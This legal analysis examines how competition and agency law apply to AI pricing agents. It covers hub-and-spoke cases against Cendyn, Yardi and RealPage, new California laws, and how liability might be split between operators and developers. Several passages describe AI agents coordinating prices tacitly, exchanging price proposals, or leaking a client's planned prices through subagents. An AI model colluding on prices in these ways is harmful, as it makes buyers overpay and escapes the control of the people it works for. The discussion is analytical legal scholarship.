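If A and B's marketplace announced that its software would limit discounts to 5 per cent, two sellers who read the message and went along with it could therefore be at risk in the EU even if they had never spoken to each other. But tacit assent differs from tacit collusion because the travel agencies had a specific message to assent to, whereas A and B normally see only each other's prices. The UK's equivalent rule, the Chapter I prohibition in the Competition Act 1998, also requires an agreement or a concerted practice.

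### When people agree and software executes

In a simple example from 2016, the CMA pursued poster sellers who, according to Goodwin, had set their repricing software to undercut every rival except each other. When the software malfunctioned, employees complained by email, in one case about having to remove the other firm from an "ignore list". The sellers had agreed before the software carried out the agreement, so automating it gave them no defence.

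Software may still affect how easily an authority can prove such a case. Goodwin describes AI tools that scan outgoing messages and suggest safer wording, which could have removed the most damaging evidence against the poster sellers. Daniel Glad, who leads criminal enforcement at the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division, however, argues in *Old Crime, New Code*, a speech of 14 May 2026, that automated pricing leaves more evidence than paper did, because software logs every bid, query and change of settings. Both could be right, because logs show what an agent did, but proving an agreement also requires evidence of what people understood, and emails are often better for that.

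### Shared tools and the missing rim

Now suppose that A and B never communicate, but each has a separate contract to buy pricing advice from the same software vendor. The vendor is the hub, the sellers are the spokes, and an agreement between A and B would be the *rim*. If there is a rim, US courts treat the arrangement as price fixing, which is illegal per se. Otherwise, they treat the two contracts as ordinary supply contracts and judge them under the rule of reason.

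Competitors who share a vendor have little need to make direct promises to each other. US courts have therefore had to decide what other evidence can establish an agreement among the competitors, known as the "rim" of a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. They have looked especially at whether the vendor's tool uses each client's confidential data to advise the others, and whether the clients know that it does.

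In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, claimants sued Las Vegas casino-hotels that used pricing software from Cendyn. The Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of the claim in August 2025. *The limits of competition regulation in an AI-driven market*, by Morgan Mitruka of the California Constitution Center on SCOCAblog, summarises the ruling. Hotels do not break the law merely by using the same software, if there is no evidence that it shares confidential information between them, but they would if they agreed among themselves to follow Cendyn's recommendations. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2026.

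*Cornish-Adebiyi* concerns the same company's software in Atlantic City. The trial judge dismissed that claim too, in September 2024, because she found no rim: the hotels had adopted the software at different times over 14 years, the complaint did not allege that Cendyn pooled their data, and each hotel could still set its own prices. Glad's speech cited this dismissal alongside *Gibson*, but the Third Circuit reversed the dismissal on 29 July 2026.

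The appeals judges disagreed with her on all three points. They thought the adoption dates mattered little, because the alleged conspiracy consisted of the hotels' continued use of the software and the parallel rise in their prices from 2018. They also read the complaint as alleging that each hotel supplied current, non-public prices and occupancy figures and knew that the others did the same. They did not expect guests to explain how proprietary software worked before obtaining evidence from the company. On the hotels' freedom to set prices, the judges cited allegations that the hotels accepted 90 per cent of the recommendations, that only selected staff could override them, and that Cendyn scored each hotel on how often it did so.

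The judges also gave weight to the economics of casinos. A casino-hotel has an unusual reason to fill its rooms at low prices, because its guests gamble. In 2019, casino revenue made up about 55 per cent of the Atlantic City industry's total and rooms only about 19 per cent. Yet the complaint alleged that in 2022 the hotels rented 5 per cent fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25 per cent more for them. The judges wrote that they could "think of no other explanation" than collusion for hotels keeping their prices up. That seems too strong, because general inflation accounts for part of the increase and a hotel might discover on its own that it had been charging too little. One defendant, Hard Rock, showed no clear trend in its prices, and its occupancy mostly rose.

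The judges decided only that the allegations are plausible enough for the case to continue. They made no finding about how the software works, and the guests will have to prove their claims. They also tried to limit the ruling's reach. When the International Center for Law & Economics asked whether petrol stations using the same spreadsheet formulas would now be breaking the law, the judges answered that the complaint described something different, a system that gathers rivals' confidential data and returns prices that each hotel can be confident the others will not undercut.

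The Third Circuit refused the hotels' request to reconsider, as Santoni (2026) reported on 5 October in *Casinos Lose Bid For 3rd Circ. Redo In Room-Pricing Suit*. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels* that the ruling could lead to Supreme Court review. Other lawyers see less conflict between the two appeals courts. Mondaq's *Leaving Las Vegas* attributes the different outcomes to the facts that the claimants alleged. Paul, Weiss' *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Claims Against Casino Hotels* describes the Atlantic City ruling as the first in which an appeals court squarely addressed how to plead a hub-and-spoke claim of this kind, which would mean that the Ninth Circuit had left that question open.

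Claims against Yardi, which sells rent-setting software to landlords, have also had mixed results. In *Duffy v. Yardi*, a federal judge in Seattle let renters proceed in December 2024 and accepted that collusion through an algorithm can be illegal per se (A&O Shearman, *Washington District Court Denies Motion To Dismiss In Algorithmic Rent Price-Fixing Case*, 2024). The court later removed ten out-of-state defendants because it had no jurisdiction over them (Bloomberg Government, *Yardi Antitrust Case Trimmed as Judge Nixes Out-of-State Parties*, 2026). On 13 October 2026 it largely refused Yardi's request for judgment without a trial and allowed the renters to seek evidence from landlords (Riley, *Landlord Discovery Greenlit In Yardi Rental Rate Software Suit*, 2026). The renters have since added more landlords as defendants (Beck, *Renters Add More Landlords To Yardi Price-Fixing Suit*,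 December 2026).

Yardi did better in a California state court. In *Mach v. Yardi*, SCOCAblog reports, the court found in October 2025 no evidence that the software used one landlord's confidential data to advise another. As with the casino-hotels, the use of a common tool did not decide the case, and much depended on how the tool used its clients' data.

The best-known target is RealPage, another supplier of rent-setting software. According to Mondaq's *DOJ's Proposed Settlement With Property Manager Targets Algorithmic Pricing Coordination*, the Justice Department and eight states sued the company in August 2024 and added six property managers as defendants in January 2025. They alleged that landlords shared confidential information, such as signed rents and lease expiry dates, and that RealPage's software used it to recommend rents to competing landlords.

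RealPage settled with the Justice Department in November 2025. Under the terms Glad describes, the company may use only historical rental data at least twelve months old and may not report rental pricing for any area smaller than a state. It must also submit to a court-appointed monitor, follow a written compliance policy approved by the Antitrust Division and cooperate in the case against the landlords. In July 2026, Willow Bridge became the fifth defendant to settle. Its proposed terms would bar it from using any pricing software that relies on competitors' non-public data.

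Other claims against RealPage continue. *DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't End States' Antitrust Claims* (Perlman, 2026) reported in October that the federal settlement did not end the states' claims in the same case. In New Jersey's separate case, a judge relied on the allegation that all but one of the landlords had largely ceded their pricing decisions to RealPage (Koenig, 2026, *RealPage And Most Landlords Must Face NJ's Antitrust Claims*). Renters are also asking a Tennessee court to let them sue as a class (Monterose, 2026, *Renters Seek Class Cert. For RealPage Antitrust Suit*).

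The settlement terms would do little to constrain A and B. They limit what a vendor can do with landlords' confidential data, but prices on a marketplace are public. A's agent can see B's price and respond to it the same day without a hub.

UK law may require less than a US court would to find a "rim", the link between competitors in a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. The CMA warns that a firm may be breaking the law if it can reasonably expect a pricing recommendation to draw on a competitor's confidential information, even if nobody has told it so. In February 2026, according to Goodwin, the CMA opened an investigation into whether Hilton, IHG and Marriott had shared sensitive information through a hotel data tool. The case could show how far this principle extends.

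### When the hub is a language model

A's and B's agents may also run on the same general-purpose model, which makes its provider a possible hub. Glad discussed three questions this raises, about agreement, intent and the per se rule, but said he was not previewing a charging theory or making legal doctrine.

On agreement, he imagines two competitors that feed non-public data about prices, capacity or supply into the same model and follow its recommendations. He argues that the legal analysis begins if each understood that its data would shape the advice the other received. He adds that most AI providers' published terms allow them to train on users' inputs by default, so a model could become a hub if competing users know this. DLA Piper's *Old Crime, New Code* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the speech, goes slightly further and suggests it may be enough that the terms mean users *should*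 know.

Training is a slow and uncertain way for A's data to affect B's price. The provider would have to use A's figures to train a later version of the model, and the model would have to retain them in a way that changed its advice to B. By then the figures might be months old. A pricing product that looks up A's current sales before advising B would be a much more direct hub, whichever model it ran on.

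Glad assesses intent by looking at the people who chose to feed a system data and follow its output. In his view, the test is whether an executive knowingly used a system to do something that would have been illegal to do directly, regardless of who wrote the code or whether the executive sent an AI agent to deal with the other conspirators. This would cover a manager at A who told the agent to reach an understanding with B's agent. It is much less clear that it would cover a manager who asked only for the highest profit and never learned how the agent achieved it.

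Glad argues that newer software does not change how the law classifies an agreement. The per se rule applies if competitors have agreed to stop competing, whether through the design of a system, shared information or an understanding that everyone will follow the algorithm. He does not explain how prosecutors would prove such an understanding if nobody had voiced it. The Third Circuit later accepted 90 per cent adherence to recommendations as supporting an inference of agreement, but that was a civil case at an early stage, whereas a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

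These answers all depend on people knowingly contributing to a common system or using one to collude. In Lee's experiment, the agents saw only public prices and their own results, yet four agents running on the same model still came close to the cartel outcome. The operators of such agents would have shared no confidential data, and Glad's account of agreement would not obviously apply to them.

### Agents that react or learn without contact

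Suppose firm A's manager sets its agent to match any price cut by firm B within an hour, and to raise the price again as soon as B does. B's agent learns that undercutting gains it almost nothing. A planned this outcome, but did so alone. According to the CMA, the Chapter I prohibition covers a predictable agent's conduct only to the extent that it amounts to an agreement or concerted practice. US law leads to much the same result.

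Contact between the firms would change the analysis. If A's manager described the rule to B's manager and B then adopted it, a court could infer an understanding. A public announcement of the rule would be harder to judge, because rivals will read it but customers also have a legitimate interest in knowing that a seller matches prices.

If both agents learn to coordinate unaided, neither firm has planned the high price, and Goodwin concludes that Article 101 does not reach this case. The managers may notice what is happening and leave the agents running, but that is weaker evidence of assent than the agencies' silence in *Eturas*, which mattered because they had received a message. A's manager knows only that prices are high and that B has not cut them, which any firm with few competitors can see.

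Messages between agents would make the case less one-sided. If A's agent proposed a price and B's agent accepted, the exchange would clearly be illegal if two managers had made it. The dispute would then be over whether the firms are liable for what their agents wrote.

### New laws in California and New York

California's AB 325, which took effect on 1 January 2026, added rules on pricing algorithms to the Cartwright Act, the state's main competition law. According to SCOCAblog, AB 325 prohibits using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of an agreement to restrain trade. The definition covers any method, including software, that two or more people use and that draws on "competitor data" to recommend, set or influence prices or commercial terms. It excludes algorithms that use only one firm's internal data.

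A separate rule prohibits coercing others to adopt an algorithm's recommendations. This could matter if a vendor pressured A to accept its agent's prices, for instance by penalising A for overriding them. The rule is less useful if A accepts the prices willingly.

AB 325 also makes it easier to start a case. Claimants no longer have to allege facts that rule out independent action by the firms. More claims should therefore survive long enough for claimants to obtain internal documents and data, which matters when the evidence is inside a vendor's software. Claimants who allege an agreement will still have to prove it at trial.

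The original bill went much further. According to SCOCAblog, it would have prohibited pricing algorithms trained on competitors' non-public data, as well as any pricing algorithm that several firms in the same market used, whatever data it relied on. A and B could have broken the second ban just by choosing the same agent product, even if their agents competed fiercely. Legislators removed both provisions, which SCOCAblog attributes to concern about deterring useful software.

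SCOCAblog argues that the final version of AB 325 would not reach *Gibson* or *Mach* because the software in those cases did not exchange competitors' data. This is not entirely convincing, because SCOCAblog also says that the law's definition of competitor data does not distinguish public from confidential data, and Yardi's software used public market information. A better reason is that there was no agreement in those cases. For the same reason, AB 325 would probably not reach A and B if their agents simply watched each other's public prices.

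New York's 2025 law is narrower and covers only residential rents. It targets software that collects data from several landlords and recommends rents or lease terms to them, so it addresses the conduct alleged against RealPage but does not apply to retailers such as A and B.

### Whether to extend liability to tacit collusion

Fisher (2026), in *New Technologies, Old Assumptions*, argues that US courts could reach much more of this conduct without a new statute. Fisher is a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, which promotes competition enforcement. He points out that tacit agreements to fix prices are already illegal in principle, and that courts have made them hard to prove by demanding more and more evidence. This is a fair point about understandings that nobody put into words, but it gives less support for applying the law to two agents that have learned to respond to each other,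 because they may have had no understanding of any kind.

Fisher also argues that courts raised the standard because they assumed that cartels were unstable and that similar prices usually had an innocent explanation. He cites evidence of long-lasting cartels in concentrated markets and argues that algorithms make collusion more durable. He concludes that courts should worry less about condemning innocent firms and more about missing guilty ones. But algorithms do not always make collusion more durable. The Third Circuit cites Miklós-Thal and Tucker (2019), who found that better predictions of demand can increase a firm's temptation to undercut its rivals when customers are willing to pay a lot. The experiments also suggest that false accusations remain a risk. Lee's GPT-5 nano agents charged more than a cartel would have but earned less than they would have by competing.

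Richard Posner, a former judge, argued long before the current software that a price rise in a market with few sellers can be an implicit offer. On this view, if A raises its price to $20 and B matches it, B has accepted, and the two perform their agreement by keeping the price there. But B's price alone doesn't show whether B accepted an offer or acted for its own reasons. Its costs may have risen at the same time, or it may have seen that customers would pay $20.

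Donald Turner, a former head of the Antitrust Division, objected to Posner's view on the practical grounds that judges are badly placed to set reasonable prices and cannot order a firm to ignore its competitors. Fisher replies that a court can order firms to stop using a shared pricing tool that keeps prices above the competitive level. This answers Turner well when firms share a tool, but if A and B use agents from different developers, it is unclear what the court should prohibit. Ordering them to use different models might achieve little, since Lee found no statistically significant difference in collusion between mixed and single-model markets. The court could instead prohibit a type of algorithm, but it would need a reliable way to identify that type.

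DLA Piper considers the existing framework adequate because the elements of an offence do not change when software mediates an agreement, and firms can check their pricing tools against rules they already know. *Cornish-Adebiyi* gives some support to this view, because the Third Circuit found a plausible claim against users of a modern pricing system under a statute from 1890. Fisher's supporters could reply that these rules do little for buyers if the conduct that raises their prices involves no agreement.

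Some defenders of existing law would accept that consequence. SCOCAblog describes, without endorsing, the Chicago School argument that regulators should err on the side of doing too little, because tacit collusion has ambiguous effects on overall welfare and market forces usually correct it. In the case of A and B, collusion clearly lowers overall welfare, because buyers lose $0.2M a quarter more than the sellers gain. Market forces might still correct this if a third seller entered and competed, but the pricing experiments leave out that possibility.

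SCOCAblog favours a more active policy in principle but concludes that waiting may be California's most realistic option. It considers making firms liable if they knew or should have known that their algorithms facilitated collusion. However, firms might then avoid investigating their own software, and courts might be unable to say what a firm should have known when the same prices could reflect competition or coordination. It also considers a specialist digital regulator like Britain's, which would need legislation and a budget.

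Waiting would give the state time to learn how these tools affect prices, and AI systems might become easier to interpret. But A's and B's buyers would lose $4M for every year of delay, and SCOCAblog acknowledges that algorithmic pricing may be harder to regulate once it is more entrenched. It also notes research suggesting that advanced models are becoming more opaque. Delay is easier to justify if the state uses the time to collect evidence from deployed agents, since operators have little reason to volunteer it.

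### Remedies without proof of an agreement

The UK's CMA states that it may be able to remedy coordination without establishing whether the firms reached a common understanding, or whether any such understanding was tacit or explicit. It would do this through a market investigation, in which it examines how a market works and can impose remedies if it finds that competition is suffering.

This fits the conduct of A and B better than a cartel case would, because the CMA would not have to find a message between the firms or decide what their managers intended. If it found that the agents kept prices high by responding to each other within minutes, it could consider changes that make undercutting profitable again, such as a delay before one seller's agent can see another's new price. It could also apply a remedy to every seller on the marketplace, including those whose agents have not yet learned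 to coordinate.

The CMA would still need good evidence that coordination, rather than costs or demand, caused the high prices, so the problems with price benchmarks would remain. A market investigation could lower the price that A and B charge in future, but it would not let their buyers recover what they had already overpaid.

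## Who the operator is and when it answers for its agent

Under competition law, a court must determine whether sellers A and B agreed. If their AI agents exchanged messages or set the prices, the court must also decide whether the agents' conduct counts as the conduct of A and B. Lawyers call this step attribution, and it is necessary even if perfect logs show which agent did what.

### Defining the operator

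Seller A is the operator because it sets its agent's goals and permissions for its own purposes. It might set the goal of maximizing profit over the year, and allow the agent to charge anything from $15 to $25 but not to sign contracts. The developer and the model provider did not choose what A would use the agent for, and the marketplace can suspend the agent but has never given it instructions.

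When it is unclear who the operator is, it helps to ask who could have changed the agent's goal on a given day. Suppose the marketplace offers sellers a free pricing agent. If seller A chooses the target and the price limits, A is the operator and the marketplace is the developer. If the marketplace fixes the target for every seller and A can only switch the agent on, the marketplace is acting as an operator too, because it is steering prices for its own purposes, such as higher commission.

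The EU AI Act classifies firms differently. A *provider* develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A *deployer* uses an AI system under its own authority for professional purposes. A is therefore a deployer, and the developer and the model provider are both providers. These labels determine who must carry out the Act's safety and documentation duties, not who pays if an agent colludes. The Act doesn't list setting retail prices as a high-risk use, so A has few duties under it.

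In its published guidance for its Claude models, Anthropic uses "operator" for a firm that reaches a model through the programming interface, usually to build a product. That could be the developer of A's agent rather than A. Terms of service also allocate responsibility. OpenAI's, for example, make users responsible for ensuring that their inputs and outputs are lawful. Such a clause may affect whether A can recover losses from a supplier, but it does not bind A's buyers or a competition authority, because they never agreed to it.

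### What agency law offers

In agency law, an *agent* is a person who agrees to act on behalf of someone else, the *principal*, and under the principal's control. A human sales manager could be A's agent in this sense, but *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes an apparent consensus that an AI agent could not. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American case law, requires an agent to be capable of holding rights and owing duties, and treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Some scholars disagree, and the Restatement qualifies its position with the words "at present".

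Kolt uses agency law to identify problems that arise whenever someone delegates a task, and to see how courts have handled them when the agent is human. He does not ask courts to apply that law directly to software.

One such problem is the scope of an agent's *authority*. A principal can rarely foresee every situation, so the law expects an agent to interpret the principal's wishes reasonably. Kolt considers a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months. The user does not specify which products to sell, which customers to approach or which methods are acceptable. A human manager given the same instruction would be expected to stay within the law. A principal is liable for wrongs within the agent's actual authority and for those the principal later ratifies.

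Under the Restatement, principals are also liable for harm caused by their own negligence in selecting, training, supervising or otherwise controlling an agent. A comparable rule for AI would let a court ask whether A tested its agent, limited its permissions and looked into months of unusually steady prices. The Restatement limits this liability to foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts that the limit suits agents whose behaviour is hard to predict.

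Agency law would work badly if courts applied it to software unchanged. A principal's liability depends partly on how much control it has over the agent, so an operator could reduce its liability by supervising its agent less. Kolt takes this objection from the philosopher Matthew Oliver.

Agency law also mainly protects the principal. A human agent owes the principal loyalty and may not help the principal's competitors, but an agent that keeps A's prices high serves A well. The buyers need protection, and the agent owes them no such duty. Kolt argues that AI agents should consider society's interests as well as their users'. That is a sensible aim for designers, but a buyer who wants compensation still needs a rule that makes A responsible.

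### Employees, contractors and software in the EU

The EU's leading case on attribution, *VM Remonts* (2016), concerned a human adviser. A Latvian company hired an outside service provider to help it bid for a public contract, and the provider colluded with rival bidders. Steptoe's *We're not together* recounts that a regional court cleared the company but not two other bidders. Latvia's Supreme Court then asked the EU's Court of Justice whether a firm could be liable for conduct it had neither authorised nor known about.

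The Court of Justice distinguished employees from independent contractors. According to Informa Connect, a firm is liable for its employees' anticompetitive acts, even if they disobeyed instructions, because employees are part of the same economic unit. A contractor is a separate business, but the client may still be liable if any one of three conditions is met. Sanchez-Graells quotes them in *CJEU rejected AG Wathelet's proposal for vicarious liability for agent's behaviour*: the contractor was in fact working under the client's direction or control; the client knew what its competitors and the contractor were aiming for and intended to contribute; or the client could reasonably have foreseen their anticompetitive acts and was prepared to accept the risk.

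Advocate General Wathelet, who advised the court, had proposed a stricter rule that would have presumed the client liable unless it showed that the contractor had gone beyond its assigned functions, that the client had taken precautions when appointing and monitoring it, and that the client had responded properly on discovering the misconduct. The court declined to reverse the burden of proof.

Sanchez-Graells welcomes that decision but thinks the foreseeability condition may be impossible to apply. The court adapted that condition from an earlier case, *Anic*, in which the firm had attended cartel meetings and could judge from them what the other members might do. A client that attended no meetings lacks that information. His objection is weaker for AI agents, because A can test its agent, read its notes and consult published experiments before using it.

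Whether A needs to rely on these conditions depends on whether its agent is more like an employee or a contractor. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101 of the Treaty* (2023) compare an algorithm to an employee or a consultant working under a firm's "direction or control", in a passage quoted in *Agentic AI* (Prompers, Ford and colleagues, 2026), a commentary from the law firm Linklaters. The firm remains liable even if an algorithm informed its actions. Dechert's *New EU Guidelines* interprets this to mean that a firm that uses an algorithm to set its prices keeps control of it by definition.

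This comparison suits a program that A runs itself. It is less convincing if A subscribes to a service whose supplier hosts the agent and can change its strategy overnight. A could argue that, like the Latvian company, it had bought an independent service, and that the court should apply the three conditions. The guidelines do not bind the courts, so this argument remains open. An authority could reply that A still set the price limits and could have cancelled the service at any time.

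If a court accepts that A controls its agent, it has established only that the agent's prices are A's prices. It must still find an agreement or concerted practice between A and B.

### Responsibility in the UK, Singapore and India

The UK's position is clearest in consumer law. The Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) states that businesses are responsible for an AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another firm designed or supplied it. It says they should test the agent, have a person check its work regularly and correct problems quickly. Breaking consumer law can cost a business up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

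If A's agent advertised a false discount, A would therefore be responsible. But an accurately displayed price does not mislead a buyer merely because two agents keep it high, so this guidance does not cover tacit collusion. In competition law, the British authority has adopted much the same "direction or control" principle as the Commission, according to *Global antitrust enforcement priorities* (2026), a survey by the law firm Baker McKenzie.

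Baker McKenzie reports that, under a position taken in May 2026, Singapore's competition authority holds companies responsible for foreseeable anticompetitive harm caused by AI algorithms, whether they developed the algorithms or obtained them elsewhere. A company's liability then depends largely on how specific the foresight must be. After years of published experiments, A can foresee that pricing agents sometimes reach high prices, but it is much harder for A to foresee that its own agent will do so with B's. The outcome in Lee's experiment depended heavily on the combination of models, and a seller often can't know which models its rivals use.

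India's competition authority also warned in May 2026 that firms could not hide behind "black box" algorithms. Baker McKenzie describes a shift towards holding the "economic beneficiary" liable, and says the authority's chairman considers businesses accountable for algorithms they use for economic benefit, whoever produced them. The chairman's statement shows how the authority intends to act, but it is not a ruling and could mean two things.

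If a beneficiary is any firm that *uses* an agent to make money, the standard covers nearly every commercial operator and is close to the Commission's. If it is any firm that *gained* from the high price, the results can be odd. A third seller, C, that used no agent might count as a beneficiary because it profited by raising its price by hand after A and B became expensive. The operators of Lee's GPT-5 nano agents would have escaped liability because the agents set prices so high that profits fell. The first reading gives firms a clearer rule.

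### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used AI from claiming in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. An operator therefore gains nothing by arguing that it left the agent alone, which removes the incentive that worried Oliver, at least as far as formal defences go.

Under AB 316, buyers who sue A must still prove a legal wrong, and A can still dispute causation, foreseeability and the *comparative fault* of others (their share of the blame). A might show that the price would have been $20 anyway because its costs had risen. It might also argue that nobody could have predicted how B's agent would respond, or that the developer had chosen a dangerous default setting.

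The banned defence may be difficult to separate from the foreseeability argument, because "The agent did it by itself" and "I could not have known that the agent would do it" often rest on the same facts. A court could distinguish them by asking what A did to find out how the agent would behave. If A had tested the agent and watched its prices, A's claim of surprise would be evidence about the care it took. If A had done neither, the claim would come close to the banned defence.

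AB 316 also does little to close the main gap in competition law. If two agents have only watched each other's public prices, there is no agreement, and barring A from blaming its agent does not create one.

### An instruction to maximise profit

Suppose A's manager typed only "maximise profit", and A's agent later proposed a price of $20 to B's agent, which accepted. Under the Commission's comparison of agents with employees, the proposal counts as A's, even though the manager never imagined it. Telling the agent not to collude would not necessarily protect A either, since a firm answers for employees who disobey.

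American courts may find the same facts harder to decide. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) show in *Operational Agency* how an agent's independence can protect everyone behind it from liability. In their example, a user asks an AI system for a report on market trends, and the system creates further agents that copy protected material on a large scale. The software cannot be a defendant, and the user's request was too general to show knowledge or intent.

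They propose that courts examine the system's observable features as evidence about the people who built and used it. The system's goals would serve as a proxy for intent, its ability to predict consequences as a proxy for foresight, and its safeguards as a proxy for care. In A's case, courts would focus on the missing safeguards. They should not treat the agent's pursuit of profit as proof that A wanted a cartel, because competing firms pursue profit too.

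Under a negligence test, A's liability would depend on whether a careful operator would have written more. A warning against collusion takes almost no effort to write, and some of Keppo and colleagues' agents responded to one. Prompers and colleagues caution that an agent may treat the law as secondary to its main goal even when told to obey it. The warning is therefore a reasonable minimum, but A would still have to check whether it worked.

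### A strategy built in by the developer

Now suppose the developer programmed its product to respond to any price cut with a month of very low prices and then return to the high price. A and B each bought it under the label "smart pricing". They chose the agent and profit from it, but the developer wrote the strategy.

In *AC-Treuhand*, the EU Court of Justice held that a consultancy could infringe Article 101 by knowingly helping producers run a cartel, even though it worked in a different market, as Norton Rose Fulbright explains. According to the Solicitors Journal's *Liability for engaging in anti-competitive practices*, the court asked whether the consultancy had helped the participants achieve their aim, and whether it had done so deliberately and with knowledge of the facts.

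The developer knows what it built. But the consultancy in *AC-Treuhand* assisted a cartel among producers, whereas A and B may not know about the strategy or each other's purchase. The case against all three would be much stronger if the developer had advertised that its customers never start price wars with one another, and A and B had both bought the product for that reason.

Competition authorities have pursued software developers, with mixed results. Baker McKenzie reports that Spain's authority fined two property companies and software developers €1.25 million in 2021 for colluding through an online system. In Brazil, the supplier of a pricing tool for petrol stations settled in 2024 for a nominal penalty, because the authority lacked evidence of an explicit agreement. The supplier also promised to keep its customers' data separate.

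Mexico's authority is considering a rule that would fit the hard-wired agent better. Under it, software providers could be liable for negligently failing to prevent collusion, even without proof of intent. This would place responsibility on the firm that could most easily have removed the strategy. The authority would also have to decide which responses to price cuts a careful developer should exclude, given that matching a rival's lower price is often just competition.

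### Rivals using one provider's model

If A's and B's agents run on the same model, each operator answers for its own agent, and sharing a supplier does not make A responsible for B's agent. The model provider may have influenced both prices without setting either or knowing what the sellers charge.

The position changes if the provider's pricing service combines its customers' data. According to Baker McKenzie, British and EU guidance allows firms to feed public data into pricing software but warns that pooling competitors' sensitive information in one supplier's tool could amount to collusion. In 2026, a Danish accountancy firm abandoned the launch of an AI tool after the competition authority warned that competitors might see details of one another's wages, costs and profit margins. The authority could act on the tool's design before any customer had used it.

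A message from the provider could also matter, as the platform's message did in *Eturas*, the case about a cap on travel discounts. If the model provider told A and B that its new version would avoid price wars between its customers, both would have reason to object in writing or stop using it. A routine update notice would not contain comparable information.

The agency-law duty of loyalty would require a human adviser working for both sellers to keep each one's confidential information from the other. Software owes no such duty, so A has to get the same protection from the provider by contract.

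### An agent that hires another agent

Suppose A's agent decides it needs better sales forecasts and buys them from an agent operated by another firm, D, which A's manager has never heard of. D's agent also works for B, and it uses A's planned prices when advising B.

Kolt explains that under agency law, a human agent may normally appoint another person, a *subagent*, to help with their work only if they reasonably believe that the principal consents, or in an emergency when they cannot reach the principal. The appointing agent is then responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. An AI agent cannot bear that responsibility, so adapting the rule would mean making A responsible instead, at least when A had permitted its agent to buy services.

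*VM Remonts* weighs against holding A liable, because D is an independent contractor and A neither directed D's agent nor knew what it was doing. The Court of Justice also said that the knowledge condition is not met when a contractor uses a client's sensitive information for competitors' bids without informing the client, which closely resembles what D's agent did. An authority would have to rely on foreseeability and show that A had accepted the risk by letting its own agent share planned prices with any supplier the agent chose.

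The outcome could depend on what A's agent had learned. If D's agent had disclosed that it also advised B, and A's agent had continued to send it prices, an authority would want to treat A as having known, as it could if a human purchasing manager had received the message. Kolt points out that nobody has a reliable way to determine what an AI agent "knows", but a disclosure in the message log of A's agent would at least show that the agent had received it.

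D operates its own agent and answers for it whatever the result for A. A should restrict whom its agent may hire and what the agent may tell them, because otherwise A could be responsible for a relationship that no person at the firm chose.

### Operator or developer

One reason to hold the operator responsible is that it earns more when its agent colludes with another operator's, so it has no financial reason to intervene unless the law gives it one. The operator can also change the agent's instructions or turn it off. Buyers know who sold them the product, but they may not know who developed the agent or provided its model. If operators are liable for collusion, they have reason to demand safer agents and compensation clauses from their suppliers.

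The main objection is that A, like the businesses that use HubSpot's Breeze, cannot inspect the model. A can see the prices its agent sets, but cannot tell from these alone whether the agent is colluding. A small seller might therefore pay for a defect that its much larger supplier could have found.

Kolt suggests allocating liability according to each firm's ability to prevent the harm and its resources for repairing it. He would consider whether the firm had access to safety tests, whether it could alter the agent, and its finances. On this basis, A should answer for the instructions and permissions it gave the agent and for its failure to respond to warning signs. The developer should answer for a built-in strategy that A could not see. Both can be responsible at once, and how they would divide the damages is a separate question.

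Stricter duties for developers could leave specialised pricing agents to firms with fewer resources for safety. Kolt notes that agency law expects more care from an agent with specialist skills. If courts held specialised pricing agents to a higher standard than general ones, large AI companies might stop making them and leave the work to these smaller firms. A's developer might also sell a general agent and leave A to turn it into a pricing tool, which would move the risk back to the operator.

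Developers are still better suited to test for collusion. A could buy two copies of its agent and run them against each other, but it would bear the whole cost of a test that benefits every other customer. The developer could run the test once before selling the product and repeat it whenever the underlying model changed.

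## Liability rules for harm caused by several agents together

A court that treats an agent's prices as its operator's own still needs a rule for when the operator must pay. The buyers of sellers A and B overpay by $1.0M a quarter, and neither agent could have caused that loss alone, because if A's agent had competed, B's would have had to follow. A liability rule therefore has to cover two firms together, both of which profit from the harm.

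### What the buyers must prove

Under *negligence*, A pays only if it was careless. In the UK, according to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and caused harm, and that a loss followed. English courts also rarely award negligence damages for purely financial loss, the only kind an overcharge involves.

Under *strict liability*, it doesn't matter how careful A was. The buyers would have to prove that A's agent helped to hold the price above the competitive level, and how much they overpaid, so they would still need a reliable estimate of the competitive price. Legislators would also have to create the rule, because competition law requires an agreement.

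*Vicarious liability* holds one party liable for a wrong committed by someone acting on its behalf, however careful that party was. Software cannot commit a legal wrong, so a court would have to ask whether the agent's conduct would have been unlawful if an employee had done it. It would have been if the agents exchanged price proposals, but probably not if they only watched each other's public prices.

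| Rule | What buyers must prove about A | A's most likely defence | Covers agents that only watch prices? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A took too little care, and proper care would have prevented the overcharge | A did what other operators do | Only if A was careless |
| Vicarious liability | The agent did something unlawful for an employee | The agent only responded to the market | No |
| Strict liability | The agent contributed to the overcharge | The price had another cause | Yes |

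*Acting with AI* (2026) would keep a fault-based rule where a court can reconstruct how a person and an AI system planned together, but concedes that strict liability compensates victims better where no such evidence exists. That evidence is often missing for pricing agents. If A's manager typed "maximise profit" once and then left the agent alone for a year, a court would have very little interaction to reconstruct.

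### Care and the amount of use

In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), the economist Steven Shavell distinguished between how carefully people do something and how much they do it. A driver, for example, can drive slowly and can also drive less. A negligence rule mainly affects how carefully people drive, because a driver who takes proper care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen. Strict liability also affects how much they drive, because they pay for every accident.

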